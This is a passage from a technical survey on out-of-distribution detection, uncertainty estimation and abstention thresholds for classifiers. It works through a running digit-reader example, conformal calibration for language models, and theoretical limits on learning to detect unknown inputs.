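Both versions solve the noise problem for digits, and test error rose only from 0.51% to 0.74% with plain noise training and 0.66% with the stricter version. On house numbers, plain noise training left the average confidence on altered noise at 94.6%, while the stricter version cut it to 10.1%. Neither version helps much with letters, which a digit reader is more likely to encounter than noise. Even with the stricter version, the FPR95 for letters was 31%, compared with 37% after ordinary training.

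The theorem also applies after noise training, since the result is still a ReLU network. Changing the network's form can remove the problem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class whose logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights. Squares eventually outgrow the linear formulas of the other classes. If a digit's logit is 0.5x and the extra logit is 0.01x² − 3, the digit's logit is larger at x = 20, where the two are 10 and 1, but the extra logit is larger everywhere beyond about x = 55. They prove that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the largest logit along almost every direction. This only helps with distant inputs, so they also train the extra class on collected outliers.

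In some networks, the logits can't grow forever. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use in some form, limits them by rescaling the numbers inside the network to a fixed size. But the limit may still be high. If a digit classifier's top logit can lead each of the other nine by as much as 15, its confidence can reach 99.9997%.

Density models offer another repair. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one density to the known images and a second to a large collection of other images. Let b be the first density divided by the second at the image in question, and let s be the share that softmax gives to a digit. If known and unknown images are equally common, the corrected share is

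(s × b + 1/10) / (b + 1).

When s is 99%, the corrected share is 98.1% if b is 100, 54.5% if b is 1, and 10.9% if b is 0.01. The correction never changes which digit has the largest share. Both densities are sums of bell curves. If all the curves for the other images are wider than those for the training images, b approaches zero far from the training data and every digit's corrected share approaches 10%.

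Meinke and Hein avoided flows and other powerful density models because they could not control how those models behave far from the data. They used bell curves instead, which also let them prove a limit on the confidence for every image within a certain distance of a noise image. When they searched those neighbourhoods for images that received high confidence, each competing method failed on at least one dataset. But the guarantee doesn't extend to letters, which may lie as close to the bell curves for digits as some digits do.

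### Averaging over many possible models

A different approach is to keep several models that fit the training data and measure how much they disagree. The hope is that they agree where there are data and differ elsewhere.

A Gaussian process does this with functions. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over functions, whose kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are related. Suppose every value has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the kernel is e^(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart, and one exact measurement gives 2. The standard deviation is then 0 at the measured input, 0.80 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3, while the estimate falls from 2 to 1.2 and then 0.02. Far from the data, the process returns to its prior. If a classifier uses one such process for each logit, it favors no digit far from the training images.

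A Bayesian neural network assigns probabilities to weights instead. It starts with a prior over weights, and training narrows this to a posterior, the range of weights that remain plausible given the data. To make a prediction, the system samples many sets of weights and averages their softmax shares. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this for two classes and bell-shaped distributions over the weights. If the logit lead has mean m and variance v across the samples, the averaged confidence is about

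1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = |m| / √(1 + πv/8).

In the outermost regions, m and the square root of v both grow in proportion to distance, so z levels off and the confidence stays below 100%.

In the earlier example, suppose the weight of 0.5 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over its possible values gives these results, with total uncertainty measured by entropy and split into its aleatoric and epistemic parts:

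| x | Confidence with one weight | Averaged confidence | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 70% | 0.89 bits | 0.77 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 20 | 99.995% | 84% | 0.64 bits | 0.11 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 84% | 0.63 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.62 bits |

Averaging over the sampled weights removes the extreme confidence, but confidence is still higher far from the data than near them. A threshold on confidence or total uncertainty would accept x = 200 before x = 2. Epistemic uncertainty is correctly higher at x = 200. There, about 84% of the sampled weights predict one class with near certainty and the other 16% do the same for the other class, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the samples.

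Kristiadi and colleagues show that treating only the last layer's weights this way is enough. They use the Laplace approximation, which takes a trained network and gives a wide spread to weights that could change without spoiling the fit. It needs no retraining and leaves the boundary between the two classes where it was. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data but also on ordinary inputs, so the builder can't make the prior as wide as possible. Their proof covers two classes, though they report that the method also worked with more in experiments.

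A deep ensemble is a simpler method that averages the predictions of several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. Far from the data, an ordinary ReLU network assigns nearly all its probability to one class, so an ensemble of them is uncertain there only if the copies predict different classes. If three of five copies predict class 1 and two predict class 7, the disagreement is 0.97 bits. If all five predict class 1, the disagreement is zero and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. Random starting weights make disagreement likely in many cases, but they don't guarantee it.

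### Evidence counts and sets of probabilities

Bayesian networks and ensembles both produce a distribution over possible predictions, which researchers call second-order uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) explain that this is needed because a single set of softmax probabilities can represent randomness in the label but not uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

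An evidential network tries to express that doubt without multiple models. In a common version, it outputs an amount of evidence for each digit, which can't be negative. The system adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get the ten shares, and it measures ignorance as 10 divided by that total. For example:

| Evidence | Shares | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 for a 7 | 91% for 7, 1% for each other digit | 10% |
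| 45 for a 1 and 45 for a 7 | 46% each, 1% for each other digit | 10% |
| None | 10% for each digit | 100% |

This distinguishes an ambiguous stroke, which has plenty of conflicting evidence, from an image with no evidence for any digit. The ten added 1s act as a prior that treats all digits alike. But the prior determines the prediction only if the evidence falls to zero, and training on digits doesn't teach the network to output zero for a shoe. In the outermost regions of a ReLU network, the formulas that produce the evidence are linear too, so the evidence can grow without limit where there are no data.

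A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, so it includes every mixture of its members. One way to get such a set is to update many priors on the same data. For a coin with h heads in n tosses, one standard set of priors puts the chance of heads between h/(n + 2) and (h + 2)/(n + 2). With no tosses, the range is 0% to 100%, which represents complete ignorance. After 49 heads in 98 tosses, the range is 49% to 51%, although its midpoint is still 50%.

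The set of all mixtures of an ensemble's predictions can also serve as a credal set. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses this conversion to compare the two representations on the same predictor, so differences between networks don't affect the result. The conversion cannot add disagreement, so if all the members give the same wrong answer, the credal set contains only that answer.

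The methods differ in what they store and in what determines their predictions where there are no data:

| Method | What the system stores | What determines predictions far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | All training examples and a table relating every pair (14.4 GB for 60,000 images at four bytes per entry) | The prior mean and the kernel |
| Bayesian network | A distribution over the weights, such as a mean and spread for each | The prior over weights and the form of the network |
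| Deep ensemble | Several complete networks | The form of the networks, their random starting weights and the training method |
| Evidential network | One network | The evidence outputs, with equal shares only if they reach zero |
| Credal set | Several models or priors | How widely those models or priors differ |

### Uncertainty about the label and about the input

Li and colleagues argue that all these methods measure the wrong thing. Softmax confidence and related scores reflect uncertainty about which known label is correct, but the builder wants to know whether the image belongs to any known class. Uncertainty about one can be high when uncertainty about the other is low.

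Some familiar images have uncertain labels. A photograph of a desk might show both a keyboard and a mouse, which are separate classes in ImageNet. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs that fit several labels. Networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, and their uncertainty separated these from photographs of unknown objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

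Other images are unfamiliar, but the network still labels them with high confidence. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about images of striped textures as about images from the classes they were trained on, so using confidence to tell the two apart was close to guessing.

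These failures are common. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on unknown objects, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. With softmax confidence as the score, the average FPR95 was 66.5%. It was also above 60% for entropy, the largest logit and the energy score, which combines all the logits. (Guessing would give 95%.)

Their example from language is weaker evidence. They used a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they gave it sentence pairs based on photo captions, 95% to 96% were accepted on the basis of the scores, which is no better than guessing. But these pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so a builder would want them accepted if the network can judge them correctly.

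### Whether more data makes disagreement less useful

Disagreement between models should help with the desk photograph, because good models would agree on it, all dividing their probability between keyboard and mouse. Li and colleagues reply that such disagreement is still uncertainty about labels and shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data, only one set of weights remains plausible, so the disagreement disappears on every input, even though there are as many unknown inputs as before.

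To show this, they took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer, using the Laplace approximation, to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the plausible weights moved closer together and detection got worse, approaching that of a single network. The earlier two-class example shows why. A hundred times as much data would cut the standard deviation of the weight from about 0.5 to 0.05. The averaged confidence at x = 20 would then rise from 84% to 99.99%, although none of the new data was near x = 20.

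But this depends on the model. In the Gaussian process example, a million repeated measurements at 0 would leave the standard deviation at a distance of 3 almost unchanged, because the kernel gives the two points almost no correlation. In the example with one weight, data near 0 determine the prediction everywhere. A last layer on fixed features is closer to the one-weight example. A large network may have many weight settings that fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for a shoe, and training on more digits would not necessarily rule them out. So the argument works well against simple models but is less convincing as a claim about epistemic uncertainty in general.

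Results with small training sets also complicate it. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained ordinary and Bayesian digit networks on up to 5,000 MNIST images. They tested them on clothing, printed letters and two collections of handwritten characters. The AUROC, averaged over the four collections, was:

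| Training images | Ordinary network, softmax entropy | Bayesian network, disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Detection by disagreement improved with more data here, although its lead over softmax narrowed from 40 points to 16. The Bayesian network's higher accuracy probably explains part of the lead at 500 images, where it classified 92.6% of test digits correctly and the ordinary network 84.2%. At 5,000 images the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, so accuracy explains less of the remaining lead. Each Bayesian score took a lot of compute because it used 500 sampled networks. The training sets were far smaller than the full 60,000 images, so detection could still get worse with more data.

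The same researchers found that disagreement did much worse on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUROC against textures was 0.56, compared with 0.96 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network and 0.97 for the total entropy of the Bayesian network. They had based the prior on weights from a network trained on ImageNet, which may have kept the sampled networks too similar to disagree usefully.

### The case for second-order uncertainty

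Defenders of these methods reply that builders need to match the measure to the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier derive a family of measures from different ways of scoring predictions. In each, the total uncertainty is the learner's current expected loss, the aleatoric part is what its expected loss would be given the true probabilities, and the epistemic part is the difference. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy formula. Zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top answer is right, gives a measure that ignores disagreement about anything but the top answer.

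Suppose one network gives a stroke a 51% chance of being a 7, another gives it a 99% chance, and both assign the remaining probability to 1. Both have 7 as the top answer, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero under the zero-one measure, but it is 0.27 bits under the entropy measure. In the paper's experiments, the entropy measure worked best for detecting unknown images. For deciding when to abstain on ordinary images, total uncertainty worked best when it used the same loss as the task. On this view, a method that does badly with one measure may still contain useful information that another measure would reveal.

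The best recent evidence for the defence comes from *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark of many methods. The benchmark used ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, so disagreement should have faded if Li and colleagues' limit mattered at that scale. On two image collections, one of textures and one of plant and animal photographs, the epistemic scores of a deep ensemble and of CreRL, a credal method, clearly beat a single network. Both collections count as far from ImageNet, though, so this does not show that disagreement solves the harder problem of unknown objects that resemble known ones.

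In the benchmark, however, a single network was hard to beat at abstaining on ImageNet images it would misclassify. Evidential networks did worse than the single network there, and they were among the worst methods for detecting unknown images. The better methods included some using distributions and some using credal sets. For abstention, the researchers concluded that how a method builds its ensemble probably matters more than which representation it uses.

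A high detection score doesn't show that the uncertainty is the right size. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes checking whether the reported epistemic uncertainty matches how widely the predictions spread around the truth. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially on this test. A builder can tolerate such errors when only ranking images, but not when treating 0.5 bits as a fixed amount of ignorance.

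For the digit reader, a small ensemble is a reasonable addition to a measure of feature distance. Its members may not disagree about a shoe, but they are likely to disagree about crossed 7s if the training set has only a few. The builder can have people label the images that cause the most disagreement and add them to the training set. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found that the zero-one measure was consistently the best for choosing which images to label, though it was not the best for detecting unknown images.

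## Setting the threshold and deciding when to abstain

The best threshold for the digit reader's score depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a mistake and on how often unknown inputs arrive.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining always costs c. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p is less than c, so the system should abstain when

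p < 1 − c.

C. K. Chow worked this out in papers published in 1957 and 1970, the first about machines that read characters. If a misread digit costs a bank £2 to correct, and paying a clerk to read an image instead costs 10p, then c is 0.05 and the digit reader should answer only when p is at least 95%. If the clerk misreads 1% of the images, each refusal costs another 2p on average, which raises c to 0.06 and lowers the threshold to 94%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost can vary between inputs. Misreading a £10,000 cheque does more damage than misreading a £10 one, so c should be lower for large cheques.

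The same comparison works when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to accepting a bad passport photo, 1 to rejecting a good one, and 0.5 to asking for a new photo. If the photo is bad with probability q, the expected losses from accepting, rejecting and asking are 10q, 1 − q and 0.5. To minimize expected loss, the system should accept when q is below 5%, reject when it is above 50%, and ask for a new photo in between.

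The rule requires the true probability that the answer is right, given everything that might arrive, including shoes and letters. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows this exactly in practice. But the system only has to determine which side of the threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%.

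Softmax confidence can put p on the wrong side of the threshold. If the network gives a shoe a 99% share for 7, the expected loss from answering comes out as 0.01, but the actual loss is 1. Adjusting the confidence to match the network's accuracy on held-out digits doesn't help, because there are no shoes among them. Language models have a similar problem even with ordinary questions. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), which tested six models on short factual questions, 36% of all items received a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

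One fix, similar to Meinke and Hein's correction, is to multiply the confidence by the chance that the image is a digit at all. If the confidence is 99% but a separate detector estimates that chance at 60%, p is about 59% and the reader abstains. But turning a detector's score into a probability requires estimating how common unknown inputs are and what scores they get.

### Risk-coverage curves

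A builder who doesn't trust the probabilities can choose the threshold from measured errors. Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, compares coverage with selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong. The builder runs the reader on labelled images from outside the training set, sorts the images by score and computes both measures at each threshold. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

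Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Error rate among the images newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% | – |
| 90% | 18 | 2.0% | 32% |
| 80% | 10 | 1.25% | 8% |
| 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 1% |

At 100% coverage, the curve gives the error rate without abstention, which is 5%. If the score were unrelated to errors, the curve would stay flat at that level. With a perfect score, the system would refuse the 50 misread images first, and the risk would reach zero at 95% coverage. This curve drops steeply and then levels off at 1%. The errors that remain on the level part have high confidence scores, and a stricter threshold there removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

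The builder can use the last column to apply Chow's rule without any probabilities from the network. If c is 0.05, the images between 90% and 80% coverage are worth refusing, because the network misreads 8% of them, but those between 80% and 60% are not, because it misreads only 2%. The total loss is 10 + 200 × 0.05 = 20 at 80% coverage, compared with 23 at 90% and 26 at 60%. These results hold only for images like those in the test, so a curve measured only on digits gives no information about shoes.

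Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measured this trade-off in seven fairly small language models. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the variation in meaning as the uncertainty score. For three of the models, the share of common-sense questions answered under different limits on selective risk was:

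| Model | Error rate without abstention | Answered at a 5% limit | Answered at a 10% limit | Answered at a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% | 87.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% | 64.6% |

At the 5% limit, no threshold qualified for Vicuna-13B in 86 of 100 random splits of the data.

Some of this abstention is unavoidable. Suppose a model would get a share μ of all questions wrong, and at most a share α of its answers may be wrong. If it answers a share a of the questions, its wrong answers make up at most αa of the total. The refused questions can account for at most 1 − a more. So μ ≤ αa + 1 − a, which means that

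share refused ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends calculating this minimum before calibrating. For finding names in text with a 10% limit, the minimum is 15.6% for a model with 72 billion parameters and 35.6% for one with 3 billion. Applied to Dong and Shinnou's results at the 5% limit, the formula gives 12% for Qwen2.5-14B and 31% for Vicuna-13B, but the models actually refused 34% and 96%. They refused more than the minimum because the scores rank wrong answers imperfectly and because Dong and Shinnou added a safety margin to account for their finite data.

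### Conformal calibration

Builders sometimes want to limit false alarms instead, for example by refusing no more than 5% of real digits. Conformal calibration finds a threshold that does this:

1. Set aside 999 images of digits that played no part in training.
2. Compute the suspicion score of each image.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the 950th smallest as the threshold, and refuse any new image that scores higher.

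The position is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of false alarms and n is the number of images set aside. With α = 0.05 and n = 999, the position is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950.

A new digit's score is ranked with the other 999. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The reader accepts the digit if its score is in one of the first 950 places, so the chance of acceptance is 95%, or possibly higher if scores tie. With only 18 images, the formula would give the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the reader would have to accept everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 images.

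The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. If the images are independent, a set of 999 usually gives a true acceptance rate within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%. With 99 images, the range is about three times as wide.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, but the reader's ability to catch unknown inputs does. With a random score, the reader would still refuse about 5% of real digits, but it would also refuse only about 5% of shoes. With a score like the likelihood from the 2018 clothing model, which rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothes, nearly all the unfamiliar images could pass without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee only limits false alarms, and only on inputs exchangeable with the calibration images, so it no longer applies if somebody replaces the scanner.

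A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate in one group. If crossed 7s make up 2% of the digits, the reader could refuse all of them and about 3% of the rest and still meet the 5% target.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) describes a system that checks passport photos against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and no sunglasses. For each requirement, the system calculates whether "compliant", "violation", both or neither is plausible. If only one verdict is plausible, the system adopts it. Otherwise, it leaves the requirement undecided. The system rejects a photo if it finds at least one confident violation, accepts a photo if it confidently passes all 14 checks, and asks for a retake in every other case.

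With one threshold per requirement, the plausible verdicts included the right one about 90% of the time, as intended. But for posterised photos, in which smooth shading has turned into flat patches, they included it only 37% of the time. The average was still about 90% because compliant cases were far more common. When the researchers calibrated separate thresholds for compliant and faulty photos, the figure for posterised photos rose to 89%.

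A version of Chow's rule that left about as many decisions open (roughly 10%) made fewer errors overall than the separate conformal thresholds. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of compliant cases, compared with 3.9% for the conformal thresholds, and both methods passed 3.9% of violations as compliant. The conformal thresholds flagged more violations outright (88% against 80%), while Chow's rule left more of them undecided.

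A 90% guarantee for each requirement is also much weaker than a 90% guarantee for the whole photo. All 14 sets of plausible verdicts included the right verdict for only 27% of photos. Raising that share to about 91% meant aiming for 99.3% on each requirement. At that level, the system with single thresholds left at least one requirement undecided in 96% of photos, and the system with separate thresholds did so in all of them.

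The test images also included 69 in which the head was too large. None of the 14 checks covers this fault, and the calibration set excluded such photos. All 69 should have passed the 14 checks, but the system confidently rejected 68 and asked for a retake of the other. Conformal thresholds did not stop it from giving confident verdicts on unfamiliar inputs. It may have rejected these photos partly because every synthetic photo used in training had exactly one of the 14 faults, so it had never seen a fully compliant photo.

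### Guarantees for language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models, but they don't all limit the same thing.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, follow the steps above with questions in place of digits. Their basic uncertainty score measures how improbable the words of an answer were according to the model that produced it. The resulting guarantee is about how many questions the model answers, not how many it gets right. To limit errors too, they use Bayes' rule:

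share of answers that are right = share of right answers kept × accuracy on all questions / share of questions answered.

If a model is right on 60% of questions, answers 70% of them and keeps 90% of its right answers, then 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 77% of the answers it gives are right. With a better score, taken from the model's internal activity, the measured share of given answers that were right averaged 75% across six datasets. This second guarantee is less secure than the first because it assumes that the model's true accuracy exactly equals its accuracy on the calibration questions.

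Dong and Shinnou directly limit the error rate among the answers a system gives. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers that would pass and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose upper limit meets the target. Suppose 300 calibration answers pass and 9 of them are wrong. The measured error rate is 3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 5.2%, so this threshold would fail a 5% target. In their proof, they divide the permitted chance of failure among all the thresholds they try. They skip this correction in their experiments, so the thresholds chosen there don't have the full guarantee.

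A third kind of guarantee limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, counting refusals as harmless. If a system answers half its questions and gets 10% of those wrong, the risk by this measure is 5%. Anyone relying on a "10% risk" certificate needs to know which measure it uses.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, show that such a certificate also depends on who or what decides which calibration answers are right. They studied models that turn questions into database queries. The usual check runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. A wrong query can pass this check by luck. For example, "older than 60" and "60 or older" return the same people if nobody in the database is exactly 60. When two experts judged the answers of two models, certificates with a nominal risk of 10% had risks of 20.0% and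 17.2%.

Testing each query on several databases did not solve the problem. The experts judged that only about 36% of the answers this stricter check rejected were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted were also wrong.

A system can satisfy a limit on wrong answers by answering almost no questions. In one experiment in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), a poorly calibrated confidence score for GPT-5.4 led two methods to abstain on every question. Kotte tried to certify error limits of up to 20% for 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, and the most successful method certified 80. Changing the questions can also invalidate a certificate. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases.

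### When unknown inputs are rare

In the earlier example of 9,900 digits and 100 letters, most refusals were mistakes even with an FPR95 of 20%. Suppose the FPR95 is 60% instead, somewhat better than the 66.5% that softmax confidence averaged on ImageNet networks. The reader still refuses 495 digits but only 40 of the letters. Letters then make up only 7.5% of the 535 refusals, and refusing them lowers the share of letters among accepted images only from 1% to 0.6%.

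The same detector looks very different when unknown images are more common:

| Unknown images in 10,000 | Digits refused | Unknown images refused | Unknown images accepted | Share of refusals that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 4 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 495 | 40 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 400 | 600 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 89% |

Whether the 535 refusals are worthwhile depends on c. Assume for simplicity that the reader would have read all the refused digits correctly. The refusals then prevent 40 mistakes, one for each unknown image, and add a total penalty of 535c. They are worthwhile if c is below 0.075, the share of refused images that are unknown. Refusing saves about 13 units if c is 0.05 and loses about 13 if c is 0.1.

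A builder facing the higher cost could loosen the threshold to accept 99% of digits. If the detector still caught 25 of the unknown images, the 124 refusals would cost 12.4, for a net saving of 12.6. Researchers use the 95% setting to compare detectors, but there is no reason to expect it to be the best for a particular bank.

### What happens after abstention

The value of c depends on what happens to a refused input. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, mention passing it to a more elaborate model or a person or, in medicine, ordering a more expensive test. The digit reader could also get new data by asking the customer to rewrite the number, or fall back on a safe default, such as holding the payment until the next day.

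Chow's rule considers each input separately, but the same people may have to handle all the refusals. Suppose 3,000 images arrive each hour and the reader refuses 5% of them, or 150. Three clerks who can each handle 60 an hour will keep up. If dust on the scanner raises the refusal rate to 10%, the backlog grows by 120 images an hour and reaches 960 by the end of an eight-hour day. Each new refusal now takes up a clerk's time and also delays the images behind it.

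Something like this happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat traffic lights without power as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation that a choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion.

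Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park, Smart Cities Dive reported, and planned an update to make them more decisive at such junctions. Stopping is usually a safe default for one car, but some of the stopped taxis blocked others. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, remote assistance may have trouble clearing such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

The builder of the digit reader can detect needless abstention by recording the system's best guess for each image it refuses and checking how often the clerk enters the same digit. Very frequent agreement suggests that the threshold is too strict. When more than nine in ten refused images are ordinary digits, clerks may also start approving the suggested answer without looking, and miss the images that needed their attention.

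Mistakes among the accepted images are harder to find because nobody looks at those images. The builder can send a random sample of them to the clerks, but the sample has to be large. In the base-rate example, a sample of 500 accepted images would include only about three unknown ones.

Refusals may also fall mainly on particular people, such as those who cross their 7s. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstention can be unfair to a person or group, and that it doesn't excuse a failure to collect representative data. The builder should compare refusal rates between groups and add the clerks' labelled images of crossed 7s to the training set. Retraining changes the scores, so the builder has to recalibrate the threshold on images outside the training set.

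## What can be guaranteed about inputs never seen

Conformal calibration limits how often the digit reader refuses real digits, but not how many letters and shoes it accepts. Guaranteeing a limit on those requires a further assumption, and theorists have worked out which assumptions are enough.

### One training set, two worlds

Suppose the digit reader receives a circle with a slash through it, and no such image appears in its training set. The image could be a zero, if some writers slash their zeros, or it could be the Scandinavian letter Ø. The builder could have collected the same training images in either case, so the reader would have learned the same rule. Whether that rule accepts the image as a digit or refuses it, the reader will be wrong in one of the two cases.

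One rare shape does little harm. If one digit in 100,000 were a slashed zero, a training set of 60,000 images would have a 55% chance of containing none, but refusing them all would affect only one digit in 100,000.

The problem is serious when there are many such shapes. Suppose there are two million equally common shapes, and a random million of them are digits. A training set of 60,000 images covers at most 6% of the digit shapes, and the reader has no information about the rest. If it accepts a share a of the shapes it has not seen, then on average it rejects at least 94% × (1 − a) of digits and accepts a share a of non-digits. These two error rates add up to at least 94% for any value of a. On an equal mix of digits and non-digits, the reader is therefore wrong at least 47% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

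Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If known and unknown inputs can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way, and each can be common or rare, no fixed number of training examples is enough for every case. Real digits are more regular than this, since a slightly thicker 7 is still a 7. A guarantee has to include that kind of regularity as an explicit assumption.

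### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalized the question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. A domain consists of a distribution of known inputs with their labels and a distribution of unknown inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples of known inputs and no examples of unknown ones. It knows only that its domain belongs to some set of possible domains. It then chooses a rule from a fixed family, such as all the rules a network of a certain size can represent.

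If unknown inputs later make up a share u of the total, the rule's error is

(1 − u) × error on known inputs + u × error on unknown inputs.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable if, as n grows, some method's average error falls to the lowest that any rule in the family could achieve, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. The learner isn't told u.

Detection is not learnable if the set includes all domains, because known and unknown inputs can then overlap. For example, a handwritten zero and a capital O can look identical. If the learner is trained on such zeros, the best rule accepts every image when 10% are Os and refuses every image when 90% are Os, with an error of 10% in each case. The training zeros are the same in both cases, so the learner has to use one rule for both, and no rule is best for both. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable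 with any family of rules, unless all the rules in the family accept the same inputs.

The proof relies on the learner choosing its rule before it receives any unknown inputs. As u rises from 0 to 1, the rule's error therefore changes linearly from its error on known inputs to its error on unknown ones. A learner can match the lowest achievable error for every u only if that lowest error is also linear in u. With the zeros and Os, it rises from 0 to 50% and then falls back to 0.

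### Separating known from unknown inputs

Detection can be unlearnable even when no image is ever both known and unknown. Fang and colleagues prove that this is the case if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, if for every input the family contains a rule that refuses it, and if there is no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. In ordinary learning, where later inputs come from the training distribution, a finite VC dimension is enough for success.

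Suppose a learner must accept inputs using an interval, known inputs fall at 1 and 3 equally often, and unknown inputs, which make up a fraction u of all inputs, fall at 2. The interval from 1 to 3 accepts everything and has an error of u. An interval containing only the point 1 refuses half the known inputs and has an error of (1 − u)/2. The wide interval is better if u is below 1/3, and the narrow one is better if u is above 1/3. The training examples contain no information about u, so the learner cannot choose correctly in every case. A more flexible family could handle these three points, but if its VC dimension is finite, some longer alternation of known and unknown points would cause the same problem.

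A tight boundary around the data does not avoid the theorem, because the theorem depends on how many inputs a rule accepts, not how far apart they are, and even a tiny disc contains infinitely many points. Ranking inputs and choosing the threshold later does not help either. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for detectors judged by AUROC.

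Garov and Chaudhuri go further by letting the learner use any rule and request any number of examples, with no limit set in advance. They prove that even this learner fails if the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs never coincide, because infinitely many domains still fit whatever examples it has seen.

### Finite input spaces and the return of counting

Fang and colleagues study detection with fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the layer before it. They prove that if known and unknown inputs never overlap, detection is learnable with a network of some size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The digit reader can receive only finitely many different images, so it meets the condition on the number of inputs, though that may not solve the problem.

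The digit reader meets this condition, but its network would have to be impossibly large. For a detector with a single known class, such as "digit", they show that the family must contain every possible rule, except perhaps the rule that refuses everything. (They assume that the family can accept everything and that it can refuse any given input.)

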